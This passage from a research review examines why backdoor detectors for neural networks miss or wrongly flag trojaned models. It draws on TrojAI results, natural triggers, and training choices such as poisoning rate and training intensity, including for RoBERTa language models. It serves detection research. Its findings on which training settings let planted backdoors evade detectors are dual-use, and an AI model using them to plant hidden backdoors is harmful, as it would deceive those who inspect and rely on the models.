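*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) also reports trouble with Neural Cleanse on CLIP, although its figures look better than its conclusion. It examines versions of CLIP adapted by prompt tuning, which adjusts the text prompt that represents each class instead of retraining the whole model. Neural Cleanse found patterns that worked on more than 99 per cent of images for both target and clean classes. The paper concludes that the detector can't use this behaviour to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

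But Neural Cleanse is designed to produce a pattern with a high success rate for every class, and it detects backdoors from the patterns' sizes, which did differ in *CLIP-Inspector*. For four kinds of backdoor, the target's mask was between 3 and 27 per cent as large as those of the other classes, assuming that the listed differences are from the average of those classes. In the clean model, the corresponding figure was 57 per cent. Mask size therefore still carried information about the backdoor, but the usual anomaly index may not give the right result, because even the clean model had one class with a much smaller mask than average.

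Another detector, DeBackdoor, does not use gradients. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), it runs the network on candidate triggers and improves them according to how often they succeed. Because it needs only the network's outputs, a loss surface that hinders gradient descent may not hinder it in the same way. The survey reports near-perfect detection across several architectures, datasets and kinds of attack. If this holds for deep networks and vision transformers, it would be strong evidence that their triggers can be found.

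### TrojAI's exceptions

TrojAI's evaluators found that detectors in the September 2022 image round showed little overall sensitivity to architecture, but three teams' detectors were clear exceptions. Reese and colleagues list the accuracy of each team's detectors on the round's three architectures.

| Team | MobileNet v2 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | 77% | 88% | 83% |
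| Perspecta and Indiana University | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| SRI-led team | 84% | 83% | 76% |

The second team's 28-point gap is too large to be sampling error. The team's 16 detectors judged about 72 models of each architecture. Even if all 16 had made the same mistakes, the margin of error would be about 11 points for MobileNet v2 and 5 for ResNet50. The SRI-led team's 8-point gap is much less certain.

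Depth doesn't explain the larger gap, because MobileNet v2 and ResNet50 are both convolutional networks with about 50 layers. They differ in size, but MobileNet v2 is the smaller one, with about 3.5 million parameters in its standard version against 25 million for ResNet50. Reese and colleagues conclude from this round that newer architectures such as the vision transformer are harder to judge than ResNet50. That is true for all three teams, but two of them did even worse on MobileNet v2, which is older than the vision transformer.

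These figures may have little to do with trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues describe ICSI's method as weight analysis. They cover the Indiana team's work in their chapters on both weight analysis and trigger inversion, so it is unclear which approach its 16 detectors used. The table includes only the teams whose accuracy varied most, so it leaves out the team involving Purdue, which had the strongest record in trigger inversion.

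Reese and colleagues also found an effect of depth in October 2024, in a round on networks that control simulated robots. Detectors correctly classified 84 per cent of the networks with the default depth and 95 per cent of those with other depths. For width, the figures were 85 per cent for narrow networks and 94 per cent for wider ones. They conclude that deep, narrow networks are harder to classify. This is the most direct evidence on depth from TrojAI, but it comes from a very different task. In their overall assessment, they write that weight analysis becomes less effective on large, complex architectures, while trigger inversion became the more successful approach as the programme moved to larger models.

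### Does spare capacity hide a backdoor?

A large network might hide a backdoor because it has plenty of unused capacity. The TrojAI report has a section on model capacity and detection accuracy, but the two studies in it don't measure how detection accuracy changes with model size.

The first study used tiny networks that run in a web browser and sort coloured dots into two classes. Its authors recorded each neuron as on or off, so a layer with k neurons has 2^k possible states. They then measured how much of this capacity each class left unused:

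unused capacity = log₂(2^k / C) − H

Here C is the number of classes and H is the entropy of the states that the class produces, which measures how many states it uses and how evenly. With eight neurons and two classes, each class gets 128 states, or 7 bits. A class that uses 16 states equally often has an entropy of 4 bits, leaving 3 bits unused. If a backdoor made it use 32 states equally often, its entropy would rise to 5 bits, leaving 2 unused.

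In networks with six hidden layers of eight neurons each, planting either of two backdoors of different sizes lowered the unused capacity of one class by at least 0.45 bits and raised that of the other by at least 0.70 bits. But retraining the same network from a new random start changed unused capacity by about 0.46 bits on average, so the smaller effect is no larger than ordinary variation. The method also compares the suspect network with a clean one trained for the same task, which an inspector rarely has.

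The second study applied related measurements to four 101-layer ResNets from the February 2021 round, one clean and three backdoored. Some levels of use appeared only in the backdoored networks, mostly in the early layers. This could easily be a coincidence, because there was only one clean network for comparison and the traffic signs differed between models. Measuring one model took about 24 minutes and 141 gigabytes of memory. Neither study gives a reason to think that backdoors are harder to detect in larger networks.

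### The best explanation

Parameter count is the weakest explanation for why the detectors missed backdoors. The four networks that Qiu and colleagues tested had similar numbers of parameters, and Lukas and Kerschbaum found backdoors easier to detect in CLIP than in much smaller models.

Depth could explain the results of Qiu and colleagues, but few others. ABS worked on a 110-layer ResNet, and Neural Cleanse missed backdoors in vision transformers, which usually have only a dozen or so main blocks. Layer type could explain the results of Raj and colleagues, but not the misses in deep convolutional networks, and calibrated inversion worked on a vision transformer. Depth and layer type may both matter because they slow the search or create more local optima where it can get stuck.

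The optimiser is therefore the best single explanation, mainly because changing it can reverse the verdict on the same network. More optimisation is only part of the remedy, since Shen and colleagues found that extra rounds improved K-Arm's search only up to a point. New starting points may help more than extra steps. In the example from Liu and colleagues, 40 per cent of runs found the wrong shape. If runs fail independently, the chance that three all fail is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. To keep the comparison fair, the inspector would also have to restart the search for the clean classes.

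None of these studies applied a better search to the deep networks on which Neural Cleanse failed, so the explanation is still untested on those networks. A simple check is possible because the experimenters know the planted trigger. They can compute the detector's loss for that trigger and compare it with the loss for the patch that the search returned. If the planted trigger has the lower loss, the optimiser has failed. If the returned patch has a loss at least as low and the detector still judges the model clean, the comparison with the other classes is at fault.

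An experiment could separate the remaining explanations by training many clean and backdoored networks on the same data, with the same trigger in every backdoored network. Some would differ only in depth, others only in width, and a third group would replace convolution with self-attention at a similar size. The detector would then run short and long searches on each network, from one and from several starting points, with both the original and the improved optimiser. If a better search eliminated the misses in deep networks and vision transformers without raising false alarms, the optimiser would be the cause of those misses. If clean classes turned out to have patches as small as those of backdoored classes, no improvement in the search would be enough.

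## Datasets, natural triggers and false alarms

Clean classes can have patches that act as triggers and are smaller than many planted ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded an ordinary VGG16 network from the official PyTorch website. They found a patch that nobody had planted, about 22×22 pixels or 0.9 per cent of the image, that makes the network assign 94 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to one class. In the backdoored ImageNet network they used for comparison, the attacker's trigger covered 4.6 per cent of the image. A detector that looks for small patches could easily flag the clean network too.

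### Why a clean network has small triggers

Suppose a network has to distinguish 30 km/h signs from 80 km/h signs in 32×32-pixel images. The signs differ only in the first digit, and an 8 is roughly a 3 with two short strokes on the left that close its loops. If each stroke takes three pixels, about six pixels separate the classes.

The network may not use both of the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. If the lower stroke separates the two signs in every training image, the network can learn to ignore the upper one. A dark three-pixel mark where the lower stroke would be then makes the network classify a 30 sign as an 80 sign, while a person still sees a 3 with a speck beside it. This mark is a natural trigger, and it is smaller than the 16-pixel square that Wang and colleagues planted in their traffic-sign network, so any size limit that flags the square would also flag the mark. However,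 the mark does not change how the network classifies a stop sign, so it would mainly cause false alarms in detectors that search each pair of classes.

Measurements on a real network show the same effect of class similarity. In 2022, Liu, Shen and colleagues inverted a trigger for every pair of classes in a clean CIFAR-10 network (*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*). The trigger sizes ranged from 24 for turning cats into dogs to 92 for turning horses into ships. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, inverting the planted trigger, which turned cars into aeroplanes, gave a size of 21, barely below that of the clean network's natural cat-to-dog trigger. Similar classes may also explain why Xiang, Xiong and Li found more false alarms on CIFAR-10 than on Imagenette, whose classes are easy to tell apart.

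A natural trigger can also come from a shortcut in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of satellite images in which schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do. A network may learn to treat the pitch as evidence of a school and then misclassify a base that has one.

To look for such shortcuts, they trained a vision transformer on a collection of more than a million satellite images in about 60 classes. For each class, they compared the error rate p on n images that share some property with the error rate p′ on n′ images that lack it:

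z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p\* is the error rate of both groups combined. For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. with all others gave a z of −14.3, which is far too large to be chance, even though this was the most extreme of many time windows. The hour itself may not be the cause, because the calculation assumes that time, place and cloud cover vary independently, which is doubtful for satellites on fixed orbits. The study ran no backdoor detectors on this network, so it is unknown whether such a shortcut would cause a false alarm.

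### Natural, adversarial and planted patterns

Unlike a natural trigger, a planted trigger requires somebody to tamper with the training. Universal adversarial perturbations also exist in clean networks. By their usual definition, they change each pixel by no more than a small limit, so that people hardly notice them, and they can cause misclassification into any wrong class. A natural trigger, however, has a particular target class and may be plainly visible.

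Tao and colleagues define a "backdoor vulnerability" regardless of its origin. The network must be accurate on ordinary inputs, one fixed transformation must send most images from the victim class to the target class, and a person must still recognise the original class. Because human recognition can't be expressed as a formula, in practice they limit the size of the change, measured for a patch by the number of pixels it alters. The recognition condition rules out the traffic-sign example in which adding both strokes to the 3 produces a real 8, since the network then classifies the sign correctly.

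Inspecting a network's weights can't always show whether a trigger was planted or arose by accident. Suppose every training picture of one class carries the same photographer's watermark, and the network learns to rely on it. The images and labels are the same whether the watermark got there by accident or design, so training produces the same network in both cases.

### How far the dataset is responsible

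If natural triggers come from the data, different networks trained on the same data should share them. Tao and colleagues tested this on eight CIFAR-10 networks. They built four triggers that each worked on a VGG13, a ResNet18 and a GoogLeNet, then tried them on the other five networks. Most still flipped more than 70 per cent of the images. The weakest, a whole-image style change, flipped around half the images on three of the networks, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. They conclude that the dataset is the main cause and that architecture and training procedure matter less.

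The test is good evidence that networks share weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about differences between datasets, because all eight networks were trained on CIFAR-10. Building each trigger on three networks at once also favours triggers that transfer to other networks. The test used only one pair of classes, dogs and cats, which is one of the most similar pairs in the dataset.

TrojAI provides evidence from many more datasets. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half the teams had wrongly flagged. They found 126 (7 per cent) among the 1,730 clean hidden models of the first twelve rounds. The share was 14 per cent in the first and fifth rounds and 1 per cent in September 2022.

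To see whether these models had anything in common, they compared the flagged models on each recorded property with 10,000 random sets of the same number of clean models. In the fifth round, on text sentiment, half of the 36 flagged models were trained on just one of the round's eleven datasets, Amazon grocery reviews. One dataset also stood out in April 2021 and January 2022. In both of those rounds, the dataset changed accuracy by at most 2 per cent on average, so the low average hid a cluster of difficult models.

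This does not prove that the grocery reviews create natural triggers. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may have had trouble with data unlike the rest, and they did not check whether the flagged models contained natural triggers. They also tested many properties against a 95 per cent threshold, which about one irrelevant property in twenty would pass by chance.

Unusual pictures had a similar effect on the weaker detectors in the object-detection round of February 2023, which included some images from the video game GTA 5 and some of circuit boards. Three detectors from the ICSI team were sensitive to both, and two from the SRI-led team were especially sensitive to circuit boards. ICSI's method analyses weights, so natural triggers that mislead a patch search probably don't fully explain the effect. An unfamiliar dataset probably changes the weights in ways that a poorly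 prepared detector misclassifies as tampering.

### Checking which features a trigger uses

Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY to separate natural triggers from planted ones after another detector has inverted them. They reason that a natural trigger imitates the target class, so it should affect the internal features that distinguish that class from the victim class, while a planted trigger should affect other features.

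EX-RAY examines feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces. It first compares clean images of the victim class with clean images of the target class. An optimisation looks for the smallest set of feature maps that, when exchanged between the two, also exchanges the network's classifications. The result is a mask M₁ with a value between 0 (keep) and 1 (exchange) for each feature map. EX-RAY then makes the same comparison between victim images with and without the inverted trigger, which gives a second mask, M₂. It treats the trigger as natural if

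Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

Suppose a layer has five feature maps and M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0.5, 1). If M₂ is (0, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.9), the overlap is 2.1 and the smaller mask also sums to 2.1, so the trigger counts as natural. If M₂ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0), the overlap is only 0.2 out of 2.0, which is too small, so EX-RAY reports a backdoor unless a further check finds that each mask works in place of the other.

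The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can also succeed by hiding the victim's features. A patch that covers part of the 3 on a speed-limit sign may make the network classify the sign as 80 without adding any part of an 8. A comparison limited to added target features would misclassify this natural trigger as planted.

Inverted triggers from clean and backdoored face-recognition networks can look alike, which is why the comparison takes place inside the network. In one example, a clean network's inverted trigger made it classify George H. W. Bush as his son, George W. Bush. In a backdoored network, the presence of Barbara Bush in the picture had the same effect. The inverted triggers from both networks looked like noise, but the clean network's trigger used a subset of the features that separate the two men, while the backdoored network's trigger used quite different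 ones.

The table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to ABS. All the backdoors in it use patches.

| Models | False alarms: ABS | False alarms: with EX-RAY | Backdoors caught: ABS | Backdoors caught: with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, second round | 218 of 552 | 19 of 552 | 254 of 276 | 198 of 276 |
| TrojAI, third round | 208 of 504 | 46 of 504 | 235 of 252 | 200 of 252 |
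| TrojAI, fourth round | 355 of 504 | 53 of 504 | 137 of 143 | 105 of 143 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The EX-RAY paper reports 78 to 100 per cent fewer false alarms for a 0 to 30 per cent increase in misses. The 100 per cent comes from ImageNet, where there were only seven false alarms to remove. On TrojAI models the reduction was 78 to 91 per cent. The 0 to 30 per cent is the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY discarded. The number of misses rose much more steeply, from 22 to 78 in TrojAI's second round and from 6 to 38 in its fourth. That may still be worthwhile for an inspector who expects few backdoors.

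The high false-alarm counts for ABS also depend on its settings. The researchers let ABS accept patches of up to 900, 1,600 and 1,200 pixels in the three TrojAI rounds so that it would not miss backdoors before EX-RAY could examine them. How much of an image such a limit covers depends on the resolution, since 900 pixels is 1.8 per cent of a 224×224-pixel image but 88 per cent of a 32×32-pixel one.

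Neural Cleanse also had this problem, wrongly flagging 332 of the 552 clean models from the second round. A detector from the SRI-led team, trained on 800 reference models, wrongly flagged only 17 of 158 clean models, and EX-RAY reduced this to nine. With enough reference models, a detector can evidently learn what natural triggers look like. This may be why only two of the 72 clean hidden models in the second round were wrongly flagged by half of the teams' best detectors, even though natural triggers were common in that round.

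EX-RAY becomes less reliable when a planted trigger resembles the target class. Liu and colleagues used pieces of a dog picture as triggers for the class "dog". EX-RAY detected all ten backdoored networks when the piece had 120 pixels, but only five when it had 200. However, the larger piece also made clean networks classify 70 per cent of images as dogs, so planting it had added fairly little. Natural and planted triggers differ partly in degree, and one way to measure the difference is to compare how well the trigger works on the suspect network and on clean networks for the same task.

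### Adversarial training and the supply of clean images

Adversarial training reduces the number of small natural triggers. Each step finds the change of at most ε per pixel that most increases the network's error on an image, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. The network can no longer rely on faint details, so moving an image into another class usually takes a larger change. TrojAI introduced adversarial training in its third round because natural triggers had caused trouble for most teams in the second.

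The next round supplied two to five clean images, down from 10 to 20. With so few images, a search can easily find a pattern that works on all of them by luck. A pattern that flips half of all images has a 12.5 per cent chance of flipping all of three randomly chosen images, but only a 0.003 per cent chance of flipping all of 15. The optimiser also tries a great many patterns, and only one has to work.

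The next table compares three detectors across these changes by ROC-AUC. The third, *DISTIL*, dates from 2025 and can work without any clean images.

| Round | Main change | ABS | ABS with EX-RAY | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | – | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Third | adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Fourth | fewer clean images, more complex triggers | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

ABS improved by nearly 0.09 when adversarial training was introduced, while ABS with EX-RAY, which already removes natural triggers, improved by less than 0.01. This difference would be expected if adversarial training helps mainly by removing natural triggers, though the gain for ABS alone is slightly less than two standard errors for test sets of this size. In the fourth round, ABS alone performed close to chance, while DISTIL had the best of its three results. The supply of clean images is a likely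 reason, but the fourth round also had triggers that worked only in certain positions or on certain classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clean images.

DISTIL relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. For each pair of classes, it steers every step in the direction that most increases

log [f(target | x) / f(source | x)]

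where f is the probability that the suspect network gives each class for the pattern x. DISTIL repeats this until the network assigns the pattern itself to the target class with at least 90 per cent probability. It then adds the pattern to images of the source class and measures the average gap between the target's probability and the source's. If the largest gap for any pair exceeds a fixed threshold, it reports a backdoor. On clean networks, its developers found that the patterns looked like noise and had little effect on other images.

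Its scores varied modestly between datasets. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.78 and 0.85 across five TrojAI rounds, with 0.83 in the first round and 0.80 in September 2022. On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks, its accuracy was between 88 and 93 per cent on four architectures and highest on a vision transformer. Its main drawback is slowness. Scanning one model took about four minutes in the first TrojAI round and 14 hours in September 2022, when models had up to 130 classes and therefore up to 16,770 ordered pairs of classes.

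*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) had already described a way to work without clean data. One of its detectors needs clean images from every class. The other can start from a single image of any class, or even from noise, and looks for a change to that input that strongly activates the network's inner neurons.

Adversarial training can also create difficulties. Reese and colleagues studied the clean models that had misled at least half of the teams. In the fourth round, the only property that stood out was a high ε in adversarial training, though this result comes from just six models. The fifth round showed the same tendency, but they didn't establish a cause. It is also unclear how well adversarial training protects against patches, because it prepares a network for faint changes to every pixel, while a patch makes large changes to a few. Tao and colleagues cite earlier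 studies in which greater robustness did little to remove backdoor vulnerabilities.

### How strong the natural triggers in TrojAI were

Reese and colleagues also searched directly for natural triggers in the September 2022 image models. They optimised patches of three sizes, either in the background or on the traffic sign, and ran each attack from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15 per cent of it and closely resembled the polygons that TrojAI planted as triggers.

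Large patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models. Small background patches usually changed the model's prediction on less than 20 per cent of images. Small patches on the sign did somewhat better, but only some on backdoored models had very high success rates. Many of these were planted triggers that the search had rediscovered. Among the patches that worked on more than 80 per cent of images from a class with a planted trigger, 73 per cent caused predictions of the same target as that trigger.

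Once they excluded such overlaps, clean and backdoored models looked much the same. No small patch on a sign worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers almost always worked. The content of the patch also mattered: black squares and random noise in the background had no effect. They conclude that natural triggers exist but are a weaker class of attack and did not distort the programme's results.

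That conclusion may be too broad. Only one of the 108 clean models in this round had misled half of the teams, so the round was unlikely to contain strong natural triggers. Adversarial training gave all the models some protection, and the patches had to work through simulated fog and rain. In the 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Tao and colleagues downloaded, natural patches worked on 88 per cent of images on average and on at least 76 per cent in every network. Inspecting a model from a public repository is more like testing those downloaded networks than testing the models in this round.

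### Is a natural trigger a false alarm?

Tao and colleagues argue that a detector which reports a natural trigger has found a real danger, because an attacker who has the network can exploit the patch without having touched the training data. They compare it to a security hole in software, which is dangerous whether a programmer left it by mistake or on purpose. Their transfer experiment strengthens the argument, because an attacker could build the patch on other networks trained on the same public data and might not need the victim's. The owner can also act on the discovery by retraining the network against inverted patches, which in one case cut the patches' success rate from 95 to 27 per cent and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points.

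If natural triggers count as backdoors, a sufficiently good search will flag every network, so the result won't help someone choose between two suppliers. All 56 clean models in the study had at least one natural trigger. Across these models, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and DualTanh, which appears to be the mask-free search described earlier, found 65. The study's own detectors, which also look for changes of style and other effects across the whole image, found 315.

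Natural triggers also seem to need a different remedy from planted ones. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored networks to resist their inverted triggers. The average size of the planted triggers rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. The average size of the natural triggers rose only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by nearly 3 points. The researchers suggest using EX-RAY to find the planted backdoors and repairing those first.

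Reese and colleagues accept part of each argument. They count a flagged clean model as an error when they score detectors. But they also write that natural triggers make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear, and that trigger searches can help find and fix safety flaws.

Whether a natural trigger counts as a false alarm depends on what the inspector wants to know. It does if the inspector is investigating whether a supplier tampered with a network, and a check such as EX-RAY is then worth using even though it misses more backdoors. If the inspector is deciding whether a network is safe to use, the trigger's origin matters much less than how small it is and how often it works. TrojAI's labels record only tampering, so its false-alarm rates are useful for investigating suppliers but may greatly understate the number of clean models that an attacker could exploit.

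## Training choices as a rival explanation

Many apparent effects of architecture or dataset could be effects of training. A developer who switches to a deeper network or a new dataset usually also changes the number of epochs, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) or the batch size (how many examples the network processes per step). The poisoning rate often changes too, as it did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Differences in detector performance between architectures or datasets then include the effects of these changes.

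The difference matters to an inspector, who can see a network's architecture but usually can't check how it was trained. If training is the cause, a detector that has worked on many ResNets may still fail on the next one.

### How training can look like architecture

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored networks that had short training and 60 per cent of those that had long training, regardless of architecture. An experimenter tests it on 100 shallow and 100 deep networks, but most of the deep ones had long training.

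| Backdoored networks | Caught after short training | Caught after long training | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84 of 100 |
| Deep | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 66 of 100 |

The detector seems to be 18 points worse on deep networks, although depth has no effect. The gap comes from a confounder, training length, and disappears if the experimenter compares only networks that match on it.

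Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose the detector catches 72 per cent of deep networks and 90 per cent of shallow ones after short training, and 42 and 60 per cent after long training. Deep networks are then 18 points harder at either training length. But if 80 of 100 deep networks had short training and 80 of 100 shallow ones had long training, the detector would catch 66 of each, and architecture would appear to have no effect. If every deep network had long training and every shallow one had short training, two cells of the table would be empty and no statistical method could separate the causes.

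Qiu and colleagues tested how training length affects MNTD, a detector that classifies models by their outputs. They used the same seven-layer network and dataset, CIFAR-10, and changed only the number of epochs. When they trained the clean models for eight epochs instead of four, the ROC-AUC for patch backdoors fell almost to 0.5, apparently because better-trained clean models scored more like backdoored ones. They also tested VGG11 networks trained for 50 epochs on all the data, and the ROC-AUC was 0.43. The architecture, training length and amount of data had all changed in that test, so any of them could be responsible. MNTD doesn't invert triggers, but the same reasoning applies to detectors that do.

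### The share of poisoned data

The clearest case of a training choice determining a trigger-inversion detector's result is an experiment on ABS. Qiu and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with poisoning rates of 50, 11, 1.5 and 0 per cent. Each series of four networks used the same architecture, dataset and trigger.

ABS detected a backdoor only at the 50 per cent poisoning rate. At 11 and 1.5 per cent, the attack still succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, but ABS's scores stayed below the cut-off of 0.88. They were also close to those of the clean network, so a lower cut-off would not have helped much. The 50 per cent rate is the least realistic of the three, since attackers usually poison a few per cent of the data or less than 1 per cent.

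Qiu and colleagues suggest that a high poisoning rate changes the network's neurons so drastically that one or a few of them come to carry the backdoor. With less poisoned data, the backdoor spreads over many neurons and ABS misses it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have disabled neurons one by one in each network and counted how many it took to stop the backdoor.

They also trained only one network per combination and none with a poisoning rate between 11 and 50 per cent, so it is unclear where ABS starts to fail. They did not run Neural Cleanse on these networks either, so the failure may come from ABS's assumption about single neurons and not from trigger inversion in general.

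Qiu and colleagues' results are also hard to compare with those of Liu and colleagues, who developed ABS. Liu and colleagues used poisoning rates of 1, 9 and 50 per cent, but published a single score of about 100 per cent without making clear which rate it was for. Qiu and colleagues could match that score only at the 50 per cent poisoning rate.

Other detectors seem to work at low poisoning rates. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) describes a method that looks for the paths through a network that a backdoor uses. It worked about equally well on VGG16 networks with 5 and 1 per cent poisoning. The same experiments included TopoTrigger, SRI's trigger-inversion detector. Its detection score differed by at most 4.4 percentage points between the two rates for each of five kinds of backdoor, and was higher at the lower rate for two of them. So a low poisoning rate doesn't always make trigger inversion fail,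 even on a type of network where ABS failed. But the experiments didn't include higher rates, so TopoTrigger might have done better at 50 per cent.

Poisoning also leaves traces in a network's weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports that a weight-based detector's score rose with the poisoned share of the data (correlation 0.27 for polygon-shaped patches and 0.51 for photo filters). Going by the squares of these correlations, the poisoned share accounted for about 7 and 26 per cent of the variation in scores, so most of the variation had other causes.

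TrojAI's results are inconsistent on whether more poisoning makes detection easier. In the February 2021 round, the share of training examples with the trigger affected detection much more than architecture did, but Reese and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of the effect. They first write that detection became harder as the share rose, then list low shares among the difficult cases. In the September 2021 round, on answering questions from a text, detectors were right 88 per cent of the time for models with fewer than about 3,100 poisoned training examples and 78 per cent for those with more. With ABS, by contrast, detection was easier when there was more poisoning.

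### Lighter and heavier training

The poisoning rate is only one influence on how thoroughly a network learns a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied it along with the learning rate and the number of epochs, and called the combined result "training intensity". They compared ordinary training with a gentler version and with a more intensive one that continued long after the network had learned the backdoor.

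Every model was based on RoBERTa-base, a modestly sized language model, so architecture can't explain any differences between them. Each model either classified the sentiment of film reviews from the SST-2 dataset or detected hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, invert triggers. PICCOLO searches for whole words, while DBS starts with blends of word fragments and gradually moves towards real fragments. The third classifies models by their weights. Yan and colleagues first ran all three on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's January 2022 round. PICCOLO correctly classified 81 per cent of the backdoored models and 96 per cent of the clean ones, compared with 69 and 83 per cent for DBS.

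They then tested 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Lighter and heavier training each made the backdoor harder to detect than ordinary training did in 12 of them. The weight classifier accounts for only six of the 18, so each change must have made trigger inversion less effective in at least six of the other 12. Lighter training caused more trouble for PICCOLO, and heavier training for DBS. An inspector therefore can't assume that a more thoroughly trained backdoor is easier to find.

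Yan and colleagues traced the two kinds of failure by measuring the loss around the true trigger in models with the sentence trigger. After heavier training, the loss was low at the trigger, but the loss nearby gave almost no indication of which way to search. This is a failure of the optimiser. After lighter training, there was enough information to guide the search to the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a detector could find the right phrase and still not recognise it as a backdoor.

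The average loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with how often the triggers worked. In a two-class task, any input that the trigger flips has a loss below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The lightly trained models had average attack success rates of 74 per cent or more. At 74 per cent, the inputs that didn't flip would need an average loss of about 17 to bring the overall average to 5.0, which corresponds to a target-class probability of less than one in ten million. Perhaps the trigger was placed differently when the loss was measured than in the attack. The explanation may still be right, but the size of the difference is doubtful.

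The effects of training and dataset can also be hard to separate. PICCOLO detected almost none of the ordinarily trained SST-2 models, but it had done well on TrojAI's sentiment models, which also used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. The dataset is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, though the two sets of models also differed in their triggers and architectures.

PICCOLO had trouble with SST-2, but the backdoors in the SST-2 models were also weaker than those in the hate-speech models, even though the study used the same training settings for both datasets. With ordinary training, the average attack success rates for the three triggers were between 88 and 98 per cent on hate speech and between 75 and 90 per cent on SST-2. The dataset may therefore have affected detection by changing how well the network learned the backdoor.

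The study used only one network and changed several settings together. It reported the effect of training only for backdoored models, so it doesn't show whether training intensity affects false alarms. Yan and colleagues present unusual training as something an attacker might do on purpose. Lighter training could also easily happen by accident, for instance when somebody fine-tunes a model cautiously, but few developers would train for as long as the study's heavier version. For image networks, *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse's anomaly index also falls when a network learns the poisoned data at a lower learning rate.

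### Training length and accuracy in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate "significantly affect detection accuracy", whereas architecture and dataset often do not. In the strongest example, the object-detection round of August 2022, detectors were right 94 per cent of the time for models trained for fewer than four epochs and 75 per cent of the time for the rest. Architecture changed accuracy by no more than 2 per cent.

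The 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all 70 detectors had made the same mistakes, its margin of error would be about 11 points.

The table shows which models were harder to judge in six rounds. Where Reese and colleagues give percentages, it lists the detectors' accuracy on the harder group first, then on the easier one. A dash means they give no clear result.

| Round | Training length | Learning rate | Batch size | Accuracy of the model |
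|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, images | shorter | – | – | lower, on triggered images |
| April 2021, text sentiment | longer (81%, 89%) | – | – | higher (84%, 91%) |
| January 2022, three text tasks | shorter (84%, 97%) | lower (83%, 86%) | larger (83%, 85%) | mixed |
| August 2022, object detection | longer (75%, 94%) | lower (68%, 85%) | larger (81%, 92%) | lower (79%, 87%) |
| September 2022, images | – | higher (3 points) | – | higher |
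| February 2023, object detection | longer (76%, 82%) | – | – | higher (79%, 90%) |

Longer training made models harder to judge in three rounds and easier in two. In the May 2021 round, which involved finding names in texts, neither the number of epochs nor the learning rate shifted accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Some of the disagreement between rounds may be noise. The 97 per cent accuracy for longer training in January 2022 comes from only 75 verdicts by 25 detectors, so it probably covers just three models.

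The results for model accuracy are no more consistent. Backdoor detection was worse on the less accurate object-detection models in August 2022, but on the more accurate ones in February 2023. Reese and colleagues suggest this may be because they measured accuracy on validation data in the first round and on test data in the second. The two measures did point in opposite directions in January 2022, but in that round detection was worse when validation scores were higher and when test scores were lower, which is the reverse of the pattern in the object-detection rounds. The choice of data therefore can't explain all three rounds by itself.

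The number of epochs is also partly a result of training, because a network that learns slowly may need more of them. In August 2022, detectors were right 95 per cent of the time for models trained without photometric distortion, which randomly changes the brightness and colours of images, and 79 per cent of the time for models trained with it. If distorted images take longer to learn, part of the gap attributed to epochs could come from the distortion.

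Reese and colleagues also list the number of training epochs among the properties that had no effect in August 2022, even though it had the largest effect in their own analysis, a shift of 14 per cent. One statement may refer to the planned number of epochs and the other to the number completed, but Reese and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

Architecture could be partly responsible too. The round had two architectures, and the decision trees may have attributed some of the difference between them to the number of epochs. Checking this would require the detectors' accuracy for each training length within each architecture, as in the worked example. Reese and colleagues give only averages over both architectures.

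They also tried Tetrad, a program that looks for possible causal links in observational data. For the February and April 2021 rounds, Tetrad linked the best detector's scores on backdoored models to the settings for adversarial training. In the decision trees, however, the method of adversarial training shifted accuracy by at most 2 per cent in April 2021. In the February round, backdoors were easiest to detect at the middle of three levels of adversarial training, which is hard to explain if more adversarial training simply makes detection harder. The influence may be real, but confirming it would require new models that differ only in this setting.

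### Backdoors that often fail

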